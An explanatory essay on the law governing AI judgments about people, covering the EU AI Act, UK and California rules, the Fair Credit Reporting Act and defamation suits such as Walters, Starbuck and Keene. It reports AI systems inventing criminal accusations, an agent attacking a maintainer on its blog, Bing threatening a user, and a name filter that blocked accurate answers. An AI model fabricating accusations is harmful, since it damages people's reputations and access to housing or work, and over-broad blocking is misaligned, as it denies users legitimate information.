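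### Other laws that could apply

Several other laws regulate judgments like the one about Berg. Some apply based on how far a human was involved, and others based on what the judgment is for or who supplied it.

| Law | What brings a judgment within it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on social scoring | An evaluation of behaviour or personality that leads to unfair treatment | In force since February 2025 |
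| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Use in a listed area, such as recruitment or credit | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | In force since February 2026 |
| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | Software that replaces human judgment in areas such as housing and jobs | In force, but duties for businesses already using it begin on 1 January 2027 |
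| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | A company that regularly compiles or evaluates information on people for others' decisions | In force since 1971 |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act bans social scoring by both companies and governments. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, including inferred characteristics. It applies if the evaluation leads to bad treatment that is out of proportion to the behaviour or occurs in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

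Berg's note resembles this in one respect, because it uses a report of a criminal case against someone looking for a home. But the Commission's guidelines suggest that a one-off assessment using data from a single specific context is usually not enough for the ban to apply. A letting agency would come much closer to breaching it if its assistant kept a running reputation score on tenants, built from years of their posts and quarrels with neighbours.

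The high-risk rules are more relevant to everyday judgments. They cover AI systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so they apply to the recruiter's ranking. Developers of these systems must manage risks, test accuracy and make human oversight possible, and employers that use them must tell applicants they are using them. A general-purpose assistant isn't automatically high-risk, but a company that turns one into a recruitment tool can become subject to the developer's duties.

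The list includes evaluating creditworthiness but not private renting, though the law's preamble mentions that credit scores can affect access to housing. An assistant that predicts whether applicants will pay their rent may therefore count as evaluating creditworthiness, while one that comments on their character may not. This is strange because a prediction about rent is easier to test than a comment on character.

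For most kinds of high-risk system, the AI Act will also give people a right to an explanation when a company bases a decision on the system's output and the decision seriously affects them. This right applies even if the decision is not solely automated, so it would help the applicants the recruiter reads about as well as those she doesn't.

None of this helps applicants yet. In March 2026, the member states sought new deadlines of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules*. The Council gave the amendment final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), about five weeks before the original deadline.

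### The United Kingdom and California

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since changed this part of it. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in the UK version.

The new articles largely reverse the old default. A company may generally let software make significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them respond, reach a human and contest the result. Stricter limits, close to the old ones, still apply to decisions based on sensitive data.

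Under the British law, the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision, and companies must consider how far they relied on profiling. A landlord who has never gone against a note would probably fail this test, so Berg would be entitled to the safeguards. It is less clear that she could claim them from the agency, because British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it. The CJEU decided that case after the UK left the EU.

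California's rules define human involvement more exactly. A human reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody does all three, the rules treat the software as having replaced human judgment. They then require a notice beforehand, a way to opt out, and an explanation on request.

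The opt-out has large exceptions. A business does not have to offer one if people can appeal to a human with the power to overturn the decision. An employer also does not have to offer one if it uses the software only to assess how well applicants could do the job, as long as the software works for that purpose and does not discriminate unlawfully. The rules also apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of more than about $26 million, and Berg's landlord would almost certainly be too small.

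### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

The oldest of these laws, the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, may fit Berg's case best. Congress passed it in 1970, when companies were compiling files on people's debts and habits for lenders and employers. Its definition of a "consumer report" covers information on a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living", if it is meant to help decide whether they get credit, insurance, a job or, in practice, a flat.

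The rules depend on whether a consumer reporting agency supplied the information, regardless of whether software was involved or a human made the final decision. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information on people to supply reports on them to others, usually for a fee. It must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy" and must normally investigate a disputed entry within 30 days.

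If a letting agency in the United States regularly sold landlords notes like Berg's, it would probably qualify. The landlord would then have to tell her that a report had contributed to his refusal, who had supplied it, and how to get a free copy and dispute it. Employers have stricter duties. They need an applicant's written permission before getting a report, and must give the applicant a copy before turning them down because of it.

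Courts have already applied this law to mix-ups between people who share a name. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because a credit report showed his name as a match for one on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, the credit bureau behind the report, had compared only first and last names. It had flagged thousands of other people in the same way, and a jury found that it had failed to follow reasonable procedures.

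The Federal Trade Commission has also applied the Fair Credit Reporting Act to profiles compiled from the web. In 2012 the data company Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle the Commission's charges that it had marketed profiles drawn from social networks and other sources to recruiters without following the Act. Spokeo had changed its terms to say that it was not a consumer reporting agency, but the Commission did not consider that enough.

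Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold under the same law in California in January 2026. Eightfold sells AI recruitment software to large employers. The applicants say that it scores candidates from 0 to 5 on how well they suit a job, using information from outside their applications, and that its profiles include descriptions such as "team player" and "introvert". They argue that the scores and profiles are consumer reports, and that applicants should be able to see and correct them. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide.

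The wording of the Act supports the applicants' argument, since "introvert" is a personal characteristic and a score from 0 to 5 is an evaluation. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a similar view of hiring scores in guidance it published in 2024. It withdrew the guidance in May 2025, but that did not change the Act.

Eightfold's best defence may be that employers evaluate the applicants, using its software as a tool. In 2019 the federal appeals court that covers California accepted a similar argument from the mortgage company Fannie Mae, which licensed software that lenders used to assess borrowers. The defence is less convincing if the software company adds its own information about the applicants.

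The same distinction leaves a large gap for assistants. A landlord who looks up an applicant himself isn't a consumer reporting agency, even if he uses a chatbot. The chatbot's provider could argue that it isn't one either, because it answers questions of every kind and doesn't assemble information in order to supply consumer reports. If the provider is right, nobody has to give Berg a notice, even though the landlord has read the same kind of report that a screening company would have sold him.

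### Judgments too small or too hidden for these laws

None of these laws applies to an assistant that is merely colder towards someone, takes less care over their letter or gives them a simpler explanation than they wanted. Article 22, its British replacement and California's rules apply only to significant decisions. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers access to things like loans and jobs, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary conversation.

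There are good reasons for these thresholds. If every difference in tone gave people a right to human review, providers would have to employ people to read millions of chats, which would also reduce users' privacy. But a hundred slightly worse answers may harm someone more than one refused application, and these laws mostly apply to one decision at a time. Similarly, if ten agencies use the same assistant and it finds the same newspaper report each time, all ten may refuse Berg a flat, and each can say that it made only one refusal.

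Discrimination law can cover some smaller harms. In many countries, it is illegal for a business to give customers even slightly worse service because of their race or sex. But these laws usually don't protect a customer who gets worse service because an assistant judged them rude or dishonest, and discrimination is hard to prove from a single chat.

Other judgments would meet the legal tests, but nobody knows about them. The EU's rules require a controller to tell people about automated decisions, but an agency that considers its assistant's notes advice will not send that notice. In the United States, people can't always sue even after they find out. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that 6,332 of the 8,185 people in the TransUnion case could not seek damages in federal court over the inaccurate alerts. The bureau had not sent their reports to any business, and the Court held that a false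 label in a file nobody else had read was not a concrete enough harm.

An applicant who is told that there are no free viewing times is in an even harder position. She may well have a claim under Article 22, but she has seen only a polite, ordinary message about a busy week, which gives her little reason to think so.

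## Defamation claims over what assistants say about people

Anna Berg may also have a defamation claim, whether software or a human turned her down. The agency's note linked her to someone else's fraud conviction. Defamation law gives people a remedy for false statements that damage their reputation, so the note alone could be enough to sue over once she finds out about it.

Most of the known lawsuits over AI output are American. The law professor Eugene Volokh had counted nine of them by the summer of 2026, in posts collected in Reason's *Large Libel Models*.

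### What a claimant has to prove

The details vary between American states, but a claimant generally has to show four things:

1. The defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact about them.
2. The defendant communicated it to at least one other person, which lawyers call publication.
3. The defendant was at fault.
4. The statement caused harm, or is of a kind for which the law presumes harm.

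Some states divide a defamation claim into different elements. Under Delaware law, for example, a claimant must also show that the recipient would understand the statement to be damaging (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

The degree of fault a claimant must prove depends on who they are. A private person usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Actual malice does not refer to spite. A defendant is reckless if they seriously doubted the statement and published it anyway. The Supreme Court introduced the standard in 1964 so that newspapers could criticise officials without fearing ruin over an honest mistake, and later extended it to public figures.

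In many states, the law presumes harm when someone falsely accuses another person of a crime. If the statement concerns a matter of public interest, however, even a private claimant must prove actual malice to get presumed damages.

That last rule may not apply to Berg, because of a 1985 Supreme Court case about a similar mistake. The credit reporting company Dun & Bradstreet had told five subscribers that a Vermont building firm was bankrupt. A former employee of the firm had filed for bankruptcy, and a 17-year-old whom Dun & Bradstreet paid to go through court records had attributed the filing to the firm. The Court let the firm keep its presumed and punitive damages without proof of actual malice, because the confidential credit report was not a matter of public concern. A note to one landlord about one flat seems to be of even less public concern.

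### When an opinion implies a fact

A statement can be defamatory only if it states or implies a false fact, so a pure opinion can't be. The leading case on the difference between fact and opinion is *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). Michael Milkovich coached an Ohio high-school wrestling team that got into a brawl at a match. After he testified about it at a hearing, a newspaper columnist wrote that everyone who had been at the match knew in their hearts that Milkovich had lied. The newspaper argued that this was opinion, but the Supreme Court held that there is no general exemption for opinions, because "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that the speaker knows facts showing that Jones lied. The column implied that Milkovich had committed perjury, and a court could establish whether he had.

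A statement is still safe from a defamation claim if nobody can prove it false, or if no reasonable reader would take it as fact. An article from AEI, a Washington think tank, gives the example of a parody advertisement in Hustler magazine that depicted the preacher Jerry Falwell having sex with his mother in an outhouse. Falwell lost his libel claim because nobody would have read the ad as a factual report.

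Speakers are also usually safe if they give the true facts behind an opinion, because readers can then judge for themselves. The table applies these rules to notes that an assistant might send Berg's landlord.

| The note | How an American court would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| "She has a conviction for fraud" | A false statement of fact |
| "In my opinion, she can't be trusted with money" | An opinion that implies undisclosed facts, so it could support a claim |
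| "She has a conviction for fraud, so I'd call her risky" | "Risky" is an opinion, but the reason given for it is false, so she can sue over the reason |
| "Her form has two spelling mistakes, so I'd call her risky" | An opinion, however unfair, if the form does contain the mistakes |
| "She seems unpleasant" | Too vague for anyone to prove or disprove |

A bare verdict from an assistant with web search is especially likely to imply facts. The landlord knows the assistant can look people up, so if it writes only "high risk", he will assume it found something. Adding "in my opinion" changes little. Listing the evidence would help the agency more, as long as it is true and about the right woman.

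The distinction also matters for Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer whom an AI agent attacked on its blog. The agent called him insecure, which is a guess about his motives and would be hard to disprove. He would have a better claim over the details it invented and presented as true.

### Told only to its subject

A complaint like Arve Hjalmar Holmen's would fail in an American defamation case for lack of publication. ChatGPT gave its story about murdered children to Holmen himself, and nobody has shown that anyone else received it. A statement can't lower a man's reputation with others if only he reads it. Courts generally wouldn't count it as publication by the defendant if Holmen made the story public himself. The same applies to von Hagen, who posted Bing's threats on Twitter.

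The note about Berg clearly meets the requirement, because the landlord is a third party and one reader is enough. The agency would probably argue that it shared the information in good faith with someone who had a legitimate interest in it. Many states protect such statements, including references from former employers, but speakers lose the protection if they abuse it, for example by being reckless about the truth. If the agency counts as a consumer reporting agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also blocks some defamation claims unless the agency acted with malice or meant to injure Berg.

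The note may not count as published if no human reads it. Suppose the assistant sends "fraud risk" to the landlord's own booking software, which then offers Berg no viewing times. She loses the flat because of the false label, but the agency can argue that it communicated the label to nobody. A court might accept this, because publication traditionally requires a person to receive and understand the statement.

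In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google for at least $1.5 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*. He says that an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results, falsely called him a convicted sex offender, and that concert organisers cancelled his performance after seeing it. Suing for defamation is easier in Canada than in the United States, because the defendant has to prove that the statement was true, rather than the claimant having to prove it false.

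### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023, in what was probably the first American suit over a chatbot's words. That May, the journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington state's attorney general. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and already had a copy of the complaint.

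According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary, Riehl then pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. When he gave it a link to the document, ChatGPT replied that it had no internet connection and couldn't open the link. Riehl kept trying, and eventually it produced a summary of a very different case, in which the foundation's treasurer, named as Walters, was accused of embezzling its money. Within an hour and a half, Riehl had established that this was wrong.

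On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason gave OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because no important facts were in dispute. The claim failed on each of the following points.

Under Georgia law, a statement can be defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have understood ChatGPT's answer that way. ChatGPT had told him it couldn't open the link, and its knowledge ended before the lawsuit began. He also knew from experience that it made things up, and he didn't believe the answer. In a court filing, OpenAI cited the warning below the text box that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

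**Negligence.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or of how OpenAI fell short of that. He argued that releasing a product known to make things up was negligent. Cason replied that Georgia law requires negligence, and that this argument would instead impose strict liability by making OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it was.

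**Actual malice.** Cason found that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights. Walters says his show attracts 1.2 million listeners for each 15-minute segment. He therefore had to prove actual malice, meaning that someone at OpenAI knew the answer was false or thought it likely to be, but he had no evidence of this. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters didn't call an expert to dispute this.

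Walters admitted under oath that the answer had done him no harm. He couldn't get punitive damages either, partly because Georgia requires plaintiffs to ask for a retraction first, and he never asked OpenAI for one.

In his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, calls the suit terrible and argues that people can learn only a little from it. The table shows how much of the ruling would carry over to a case like Berg's.

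| Ground | Did it depend on a sceptical reader? | Did it depend on warnings? | In a claim by Berg |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement of actual fact | Yes | Yes | The landlord had no reason for doubt, and saw no warning unless the agency passed one on |
| No negligence | No | Partly | She would need evidence of how a careful agency checks identities |
| No actual malice | No | Partly | As a private person she probably wouldn't need to prove it |
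| No damages | Indirectly, since Riehl believed nothing | No | She can point to the flat, if the note cost her it |

The ruling's treatment of warnings is its most disputed part. Goldman points out that if warnings are enough to defeat liability, these lawsuits are pointless. Volokh argued in 2023 that a statement can be defamatory even if readers know it may well be wrong. Someone who passes on a rumour is normally responsible for it even if they call it a rumour. He also noted that people may trust a chatbot more as it improves, so the remaining errors could do more damage.

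Volokh has the better argument where the reader has no way to check. Riehl had the real complaint, but a landlord with 50 applications is unlikely to look up the court record behind each note, and he can't tell from a general warning that AI makes mistakes which note is wrong. If he knows that 95% of the notes are accurate, he may rationally refuse an applicant because of a single note. Cason's reasoning also concerned a reader "in Riehl's position", so it need not apply to more trusting readers.

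The negligence ruling could especially help large providers. Goldman observes that OpenAI more or less sets the standard of care for its industry, so it will probably always meet that standard, while a smaller company may not. Negligence would be a different question in Berg's case because the agency, unlike OpenAI, sent a specific accusation to a specific reader and could have prevented the mistake by comparing two dates of birth.

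### Whose words are they?

Even if an answer is defamatory, the provider may argue that it didn't make the statement. OpenAI's terms of use, as quoted in its filing in the Walters case, describe ChatGPT as a tool for producing "draft language" and make users take "ultimate responsibility" for anything they publish. This argument seems fair when a user publishes a chatbot's text under their own name, but it is much less convincing for the chatbot's initial communication to the user. In that case, Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit and contributed nothing to the embezzlement story except a link.

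In the United States, the best-known defence for internet companies is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It prevents courts from treating the provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information that came from someone else. If a Facebook user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook. A company loses this protection for content it is even partly responsible for creating or developing.

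A language model composes its answers, so an accusation it invents is hard to describe as someone else's information. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), Volokh and Jane Bambauer, also a law professor, discuss why Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar suggestion from the bench in a 2023 case about YouTube's recommendations, but the Supreme Court decided that case without settling how far Section 230 goes. The rulings in the Walters and Starbuck cases don't settle it either. In Starbuck's case, Google moved to dismiss on three other grounds.

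A defamation claim depends heavily on how the assistant's answer relates to its sources. If the assistant quotes a defamatory web page word for word and links to it, the provider can plausibly say that the page's author supplied the information. The provider has no basis for that argument if the accusation appears on no web page. Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* describes such a suit, in which a Utah man says that allegations that he committed sex crimes existed only in Google's AI Overview.

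The hard cases lie between these two. The eighth and ninth suits on Volokh's list allege that an AI system mischaracterised real sources, not that it invented claims. The note about Berg is a similar case. The assistant took a newspaper's accurate report about another woman and said it was about the applicant. The only false statement was the assistant's own, so Section 230 should not protect its provider from a claim over it.

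Section 230 protects users of online services as well as providers, so the agency might argue that it merely forwarded information from the assistant's provider. But the agency set the assistant to screen applicants and sent the assistant's notes to landlords as part of its own service, so a court could well find that it helped create the notes.

### The Munich ruling

On 28 May 2026, the Munich I Regional Court in Germany ordered Google to stop repeating certain false claims about two Munich publishers. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* describes the decision as the first German ruling to hold Google directly responsible for defamatory text in an AI Overview.

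According to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*, the problem appeared when people searched for the publishing house Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond together with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete was suggesting. Google's AI overview began with "Yes" and said the company was known for dubious business practices, such as subscription traps and content that stayed locked after customers had paid. The AI had confused the publishers with other companies suspected of fraud. The publishers sent Google a formal demand to stop, but Google didn't correct the text, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

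Google argued that it was only running a search engine, and search engines have some protection because they send readers to pages that other people wrote. The court found that the overview contained "independent, new, and substantive statements", some of which appeared in none of the search results. The judges also considered that only Google could remove the false statement, because no website had published it. When a website publishes a false statement, the victim can sue the website, and Google's link then leads nowhere or to a corrected page.

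This reasoning is persuasive, and it applies equally to a chatbot. It also fits earlier German rulings. In 2024 a court in Kiel held a business information service responsible after its software attached another company's official notice to the claimant's name, which made the claimant, a healthy firm, appear to face deletion from the register for lack of assets. The service said that the process was fully automatic. The court replied, in effect, that the service had chosen to use the software. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI after its chatbot Grok posted a false claim about the funding of Campact, a campaigning group.

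The Munich order is a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court issues before any full trial, so it is less final than some headlines suggested. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* notes that the order covers a specific set of claims. Google said it would appeal. Germany's Federal Court of Justice doesn't hear appeals in preliminary injunction cases, though some reports expected this one to get there. Munich's higher regional court would therefore normally have the last word unless the publishers also bring a full lawsuit. No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

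### Does a complaint create fault?

German courts can order someone to stop making a false statement without finding them at fault. An American claimant has to prove fault, which is difficult with generated text because no employee reads an answer before the user does, so nobody at the company knows that it is false. General awareness that the system makes mistakes wasn't enough in the Walters case. But if the person concerned writes to the provider and the same accusation keeps appearing, somebody at the company then knows that it is false.

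Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, has brought two defamation suits over what AI assistants said about him. In April 2025 he sued Meta over false claims by its AI. They settled in August, and he then advised Meta on AI bias. The settlement set no precedent and doesn't show who would have won.

His case against Google has gone further. Starbuck's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Google's AI products portrayed him as a child rapist and serial sexual abuser, among other things. In December 2023 he learned that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist, and he complained on X, tagging the company and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day. Two months later he complained publicly again, and the employee told him she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from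 him on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

He is suing over 22 answers from after those letters, the first dated 14 August and the last 17 October. They include claims about convictions, restraining orders and an ex-wife who doesn't exist, and a claim that he had shot a man in the leg. Google hasn't argued that any of these claims is true.

On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a Delaware court assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks only whether he could conceivably win, so Adams decided very little about AI. Google had accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI's output can be defamatory.

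On publication, Google mainly argued that Starbuck hadn't identified who had seen the answers or in what circumstances. He had described two people who approached him in 2025. One asked whether assault allegations were true, and the other believed he had joined the attack on the US Capitol. He had also alleged that Google's AI "admitted" giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a system he called a habitual liar. Adams answered that the figure was at least possible.

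Google also relied on Walters. Adams found the comparison unhelpful because Cason ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, including evidence of which warnings Riehl had seen. Starbuck's complaint didn't mention any warnings, and Adams couldn't tell who had seen which warnings. Delaware law also doesn't require a reader to have believed the statement.

On actual malice, the judge considered it possible that the letters had identified the same 22 claims and had reached the people responsible, who could have acted but didn't. Starbuck will eventually have to prove all this. Because Google is a company, he must "bring home" actual malice to the people responsible for the publication, and it is unclear who they are when software writes the text. Google suggested that a letter to its lawyers wasn't notice to its engineers, but Adams wasn't prepared to assume that.

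She also let him rely on a second "admission", in which the AI reportedly described a deliberate bias against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Claims Journal (2026) quotes her as saying it would be premature to discount the possibility that the system can understand its own programming.

Both admissions are very weak evidence. A chatbot doesn't normally have access to other people's conversations, and a model's account of its own workings is just more generated text. A user who asks a chatbot whether its makers rigged it against him has already suggested the answer. Adams left Google free to show this later. The outcome also depended a lot on what the Hoover Institution calls Delaware's unusually permissive pleading rules.

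The letters are more promising, but they have gaps too. The court hasn't seen them, and they can't have warned Google about the shooting claim unless its AI had already made that claim by August. The first answer in the case also came only two weeks after the first letter, which raises the question of how long a provider should have to respond. By October, lack of time would be a much weaker excuse.

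### Keene v. Google

James Keene's case may show the effect of notice more clearly, because he says that Google admitted the mistake. Keene went to prison for a drug offence in the 1990s, and the FBI had him befriend a suspected serial killer there, a story told in the television series *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence, and later as serving it for murdering three women. The overview cited Wikipedia, which, according to the complaint, didn't contain that claim. The summary had probably merged him with the man he informed on.

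Keene says he complained to Google twice that May and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised privately for an unknown error by its AI. He sued in Illinois. According to Mealey's' *Google* (2026), Google argued in a January 2026 brief, apparently in this case, that its disclaimers meant ordinary users wouldn't take the overviews as fact. In September the federal judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case go ahead. The parties disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared at all, and he found he couldn't resolve that without evidence. He treated Keene as a limited public figure, so Keene too must prove actual malice.

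The amended complaint of 14 October lists further answers from 2026. On 15 June, an overview again said he was serving a life sentence, this time naming a prison town. One in July called him a "successful drug/gun dealer", and another in late September called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Keene denies ever selling guns or being a kingpin. The complaint's claims are still allegations, and Google hadn't responded to the new complaint by mid-October.

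If the dates are right, the false claim that Keene, who is free, is serving a life sentence reappeared more than a year after he first complained to Google about it. That is much better evidence of fault than anything Walters had. Keene's case over the later descriptions is weaker. His 2025 complaints were about murders, and it isn't obvious that they also put Google on notice about guns. "Kingpin" is also partly a matter of judgment when applied to someone who did go to prison over drugs.

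A company that loses customers may find it easier to prove damage. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 after an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* describes the case. A federal court later sent it back to state court because Google had missed a deadline. If the Minnesota courts treat Wolf River as a private claimant, it may need to prove only negligence. The case would then be a better test than Starbuck's or Keene's of how careful a provider has to be.

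### The case for liability after notice

Volokh set out the theory behind these claims in *Large Libel Models? Liability for AI Output* (2023). He accepts that a provider doesn't act with actual malice merely because it knows that some of its system's answers will be false, since every newspaper knows the same about its next edition. The test is what the provider knows about a particular statement. Volokh argues that if someone shows the provider that its system is making a specific false accusation against them, and the provider could block it but doesn't, the provider is knowingly or recklessly letting the accusation continue.

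A 1952 California case is a precedent for something similar. Someone had written a woman's name on the wall of a tavern's toilet, with a message about her morals. Her husband phoned the bartender and asked him to remove it. The bartender said he was busy and would get to it later, but it was still there that evening. The court held that a jury could find the tavern's owners responsible, although they hadn't written the message.

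Volokh also suggests that private claimants, who need to prove only negligence, could show that the provider skipped a reasonable precaution, such as using software to check whether a quotation attributed to a newspaper exists. This would avoid the weakness in Walters's argument, because it identifies something a careful company would have done instead of treating every error as negligence.

A common objection to notice-based liability is that it leads companies to remove statements on demand. A federal appeals court gave this reason in 1997 when it decided that Section 230 protects companies from defamation claims even after a complaint. It feared that anybody who disliked a statement could send a notice, and that a company with millions of posts would find it easier to delete the statement than to investigate. An AI provider has the same incentive, because an accurate sentence about a corrupt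 contractor earns it almost nothing and could be very expensive to defend in court.

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off its answers whenever it was about to print certain names, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue after ChatGPT described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. ChatGPT had also falsely accused Turley, an American law professor, of sexual harassment. The filter stopped ChatGPT from repeating these false claims, but it also prevented voters in Hood's town from asking it what their mayor had done, and it affected everyone else with the same names.

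The risk of over-removal depends on the sources behind an accusation. If no source supports it, as Starbuck says of all 22 answers, the provider can check that fairly easily and the public loses nothing when the accusation is removed. If several newspapers support it and the subject disputes them, the provider has no good way to decide who is right. Liability would do less damage if a notice had to identify the false statement and explain what was wrong with it. It would also help if the provider could rely on a published source unless the complainant produced better evidence, because a person with a real conviction would then gain nothing by complaining.

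The other main objection is that notice is hard to apply to generated text. The message on the tavern wall stayed the same until someone cleaned it off. An AI answer exists only once a user asks for it, and the next one may be worded differently or contain a new accusation. Google made a version of this argument against Starbuck, saying he should have explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no rule that required Starbuck to do so at this stage, but Starbuck will probably have to address it before a jury.

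This objection is stronger against a duty to prevent every future falsehood about a person than against a duty to deal with one accusation, however it is worded. A provider can check a model's answers about James Keene for mentions of a life sentence without predicting the exact wording. The objection also does little to excuse a provider that did nothing. A provider should be judged by comparing what it did after the letter with what it could reasonably have done, which requires evidence about the system that only the provider has. Starbuck and Keene may now get some of that evidence, because American courts make both sides hand over relevant documents before trial.

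### What an order can achieve when answers vary

American courts mainly award money in defamation cases. They are very reluctant to forbid speech before deciding whether it is true, although after a final judgment many will order a defendant not to repeat the statements found to be false. Damages can compensate Keene for past harm and give Google a reason to improve its system, but they don't change what later users read.

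A German injunction works faster. The publishers didn't have to prove what Google knew, and Google faces a fine if it repeats the claims. German courts generally treat such an order as covering statements with the same essential content, so a provider can't avoid the order by rephrasing, which makes it well suited to generated text. But a different accusation against the same publishers would need a new order.

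It is hard to tell whether a provider has complied. If a false accusation appears independently in one answer in 20, there is a 60% chance that ten test answers will all be clean, so a provider that tests a repair with ten questions could easily conclude that the problem has gone. To be 95% confident that the accusation appears in fewer than 1% of answers, a tester needs about 300 clean answers in a row. Even at 1%, 10,000 people asking about Keene would produce about 100 false accounts of him. Real users also word their questions in ways that testers don't think of, as in Munich, where the trouble started with the single word "scam".

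The same arithmetic applies to claimants, who can't be sure that the accusation has stopped just because they get a clean answer today. A false answer alone also doesn't prove that anyone else received one. Dated screenshots from several people are better evidence. Keene's amended complaint names people who allegedly saw the same or similar results.

If a court orders a provider never to produce a certain statement again, the provider can be sure of obeying only by blocking the claimant's name altogether. The court could instead require the provider to check every answer that mentions the claimant for the accusation, test the system with an agreed set of questions, and report how often the accusation still appears. With this approach, the court accepts a few failures in order to keep accurate information available.

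Shared names complicate even a narrow court order. Suppose a court tells the provider to stop linking Anna Berg with fraud, but 50 women have that name and one of them was convicted of fraud, which a newspaper may lawfully report. A filter that looks only for the name and the word "fraud" would protect the other 49 but also hide a true report about her. To avoid this, the provider would need to know which Anna Berg each user means, which would require holding more personal data about all 50 women.

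The note that the agency has already sent is much easier to correct, because its wording is fixed and it has one known reader. The agency could write to the landlord the same day to say that the conviction belongs to someone else, though the landlord may already have let the flat. A chatbot provider that keeps its users' conversations could also send a correction to everyone who received a false answer about a particular person, but it would have to search the conversations to find those users.

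## Refusing to judge people

Legal remedies mostly help after an assistant has written something damaging. A provider can try to prevent the damage by training its model to decline certain requests or by adding software that blocks certain answers. "Don't judge people" is too vague for either purpose, because it could forbid anything from naming who wrote an anonymous letter to being short with a rude customer.

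### What a refusal rule could forbid

The table lists five possible rules, roughly from narrow to broad, with a good answer under each.

| What the rule forbids | Situation | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying an unnamed person | A café owner wants to know who wrote an anonymous review | "I can't work out who wrote this. I can help you reply to it or report it to the site." |
| Giving private details | A resident wants a councillor's home address | "I can't give out home addresses. You can reach her through the council office." |
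| Compiling a profile | A user wants everything there is about a new neighbour | "I won't put together a file on him. If his building work worries you, I can help you check whether it has a permit." |
| Passing a person-level judgment | A landlord asks whether an applicant is trustworthy | "I can't tell you that. Her payslips show €3,200 a month, and her last landlord confirms that she paid on time." |
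| Acting on a judgment | An applicant who has written angry posts online asks to view a flat | "You can see it on Thursday at five." |

An assistant can follow any one of these rules and break the others. It could refuse to call a woman untrustworthy and still tell a stranger where she lives.

A rule against acting on judgments is the hardest of the five to check, because following it doesn't look like refusing. In the answer about Thursday, the applicant gets what anyone else would get. A tester can tell from one answer whether an assistant has called someone unreliable, but not whether it treats them as unreliable. Telling a model what not to write also doesn't remove hidden estimates of the user, such as the ones researchers found inside Llama 2.

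A refusal can also reveal the assistant's judgment. Suppose a landlord's assistant searches for every applicant's name, writes "nothing of concern" about most of them, and declines to comment on anyone who seems to have a conviction. The landlord will soon learn what "I can't comment" means. He will also know less than if he had read the newspaper report of the conviction, because he can't see that only the name connects it to the applicant. The assistant can avoid this by refusing because of what it was asked, before it searches, and by doing so for every applicant.

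### The argument for refusing verdicts

The case for a rule against person-level judgments, as distinct from facts about people, has four premises:

1. An assistant's verdicts on people are often wrong, or nobody can check them.
2. The person judged seldom sees the verdict and can't answer it.
3. One model's mistake repeats across many conversations.
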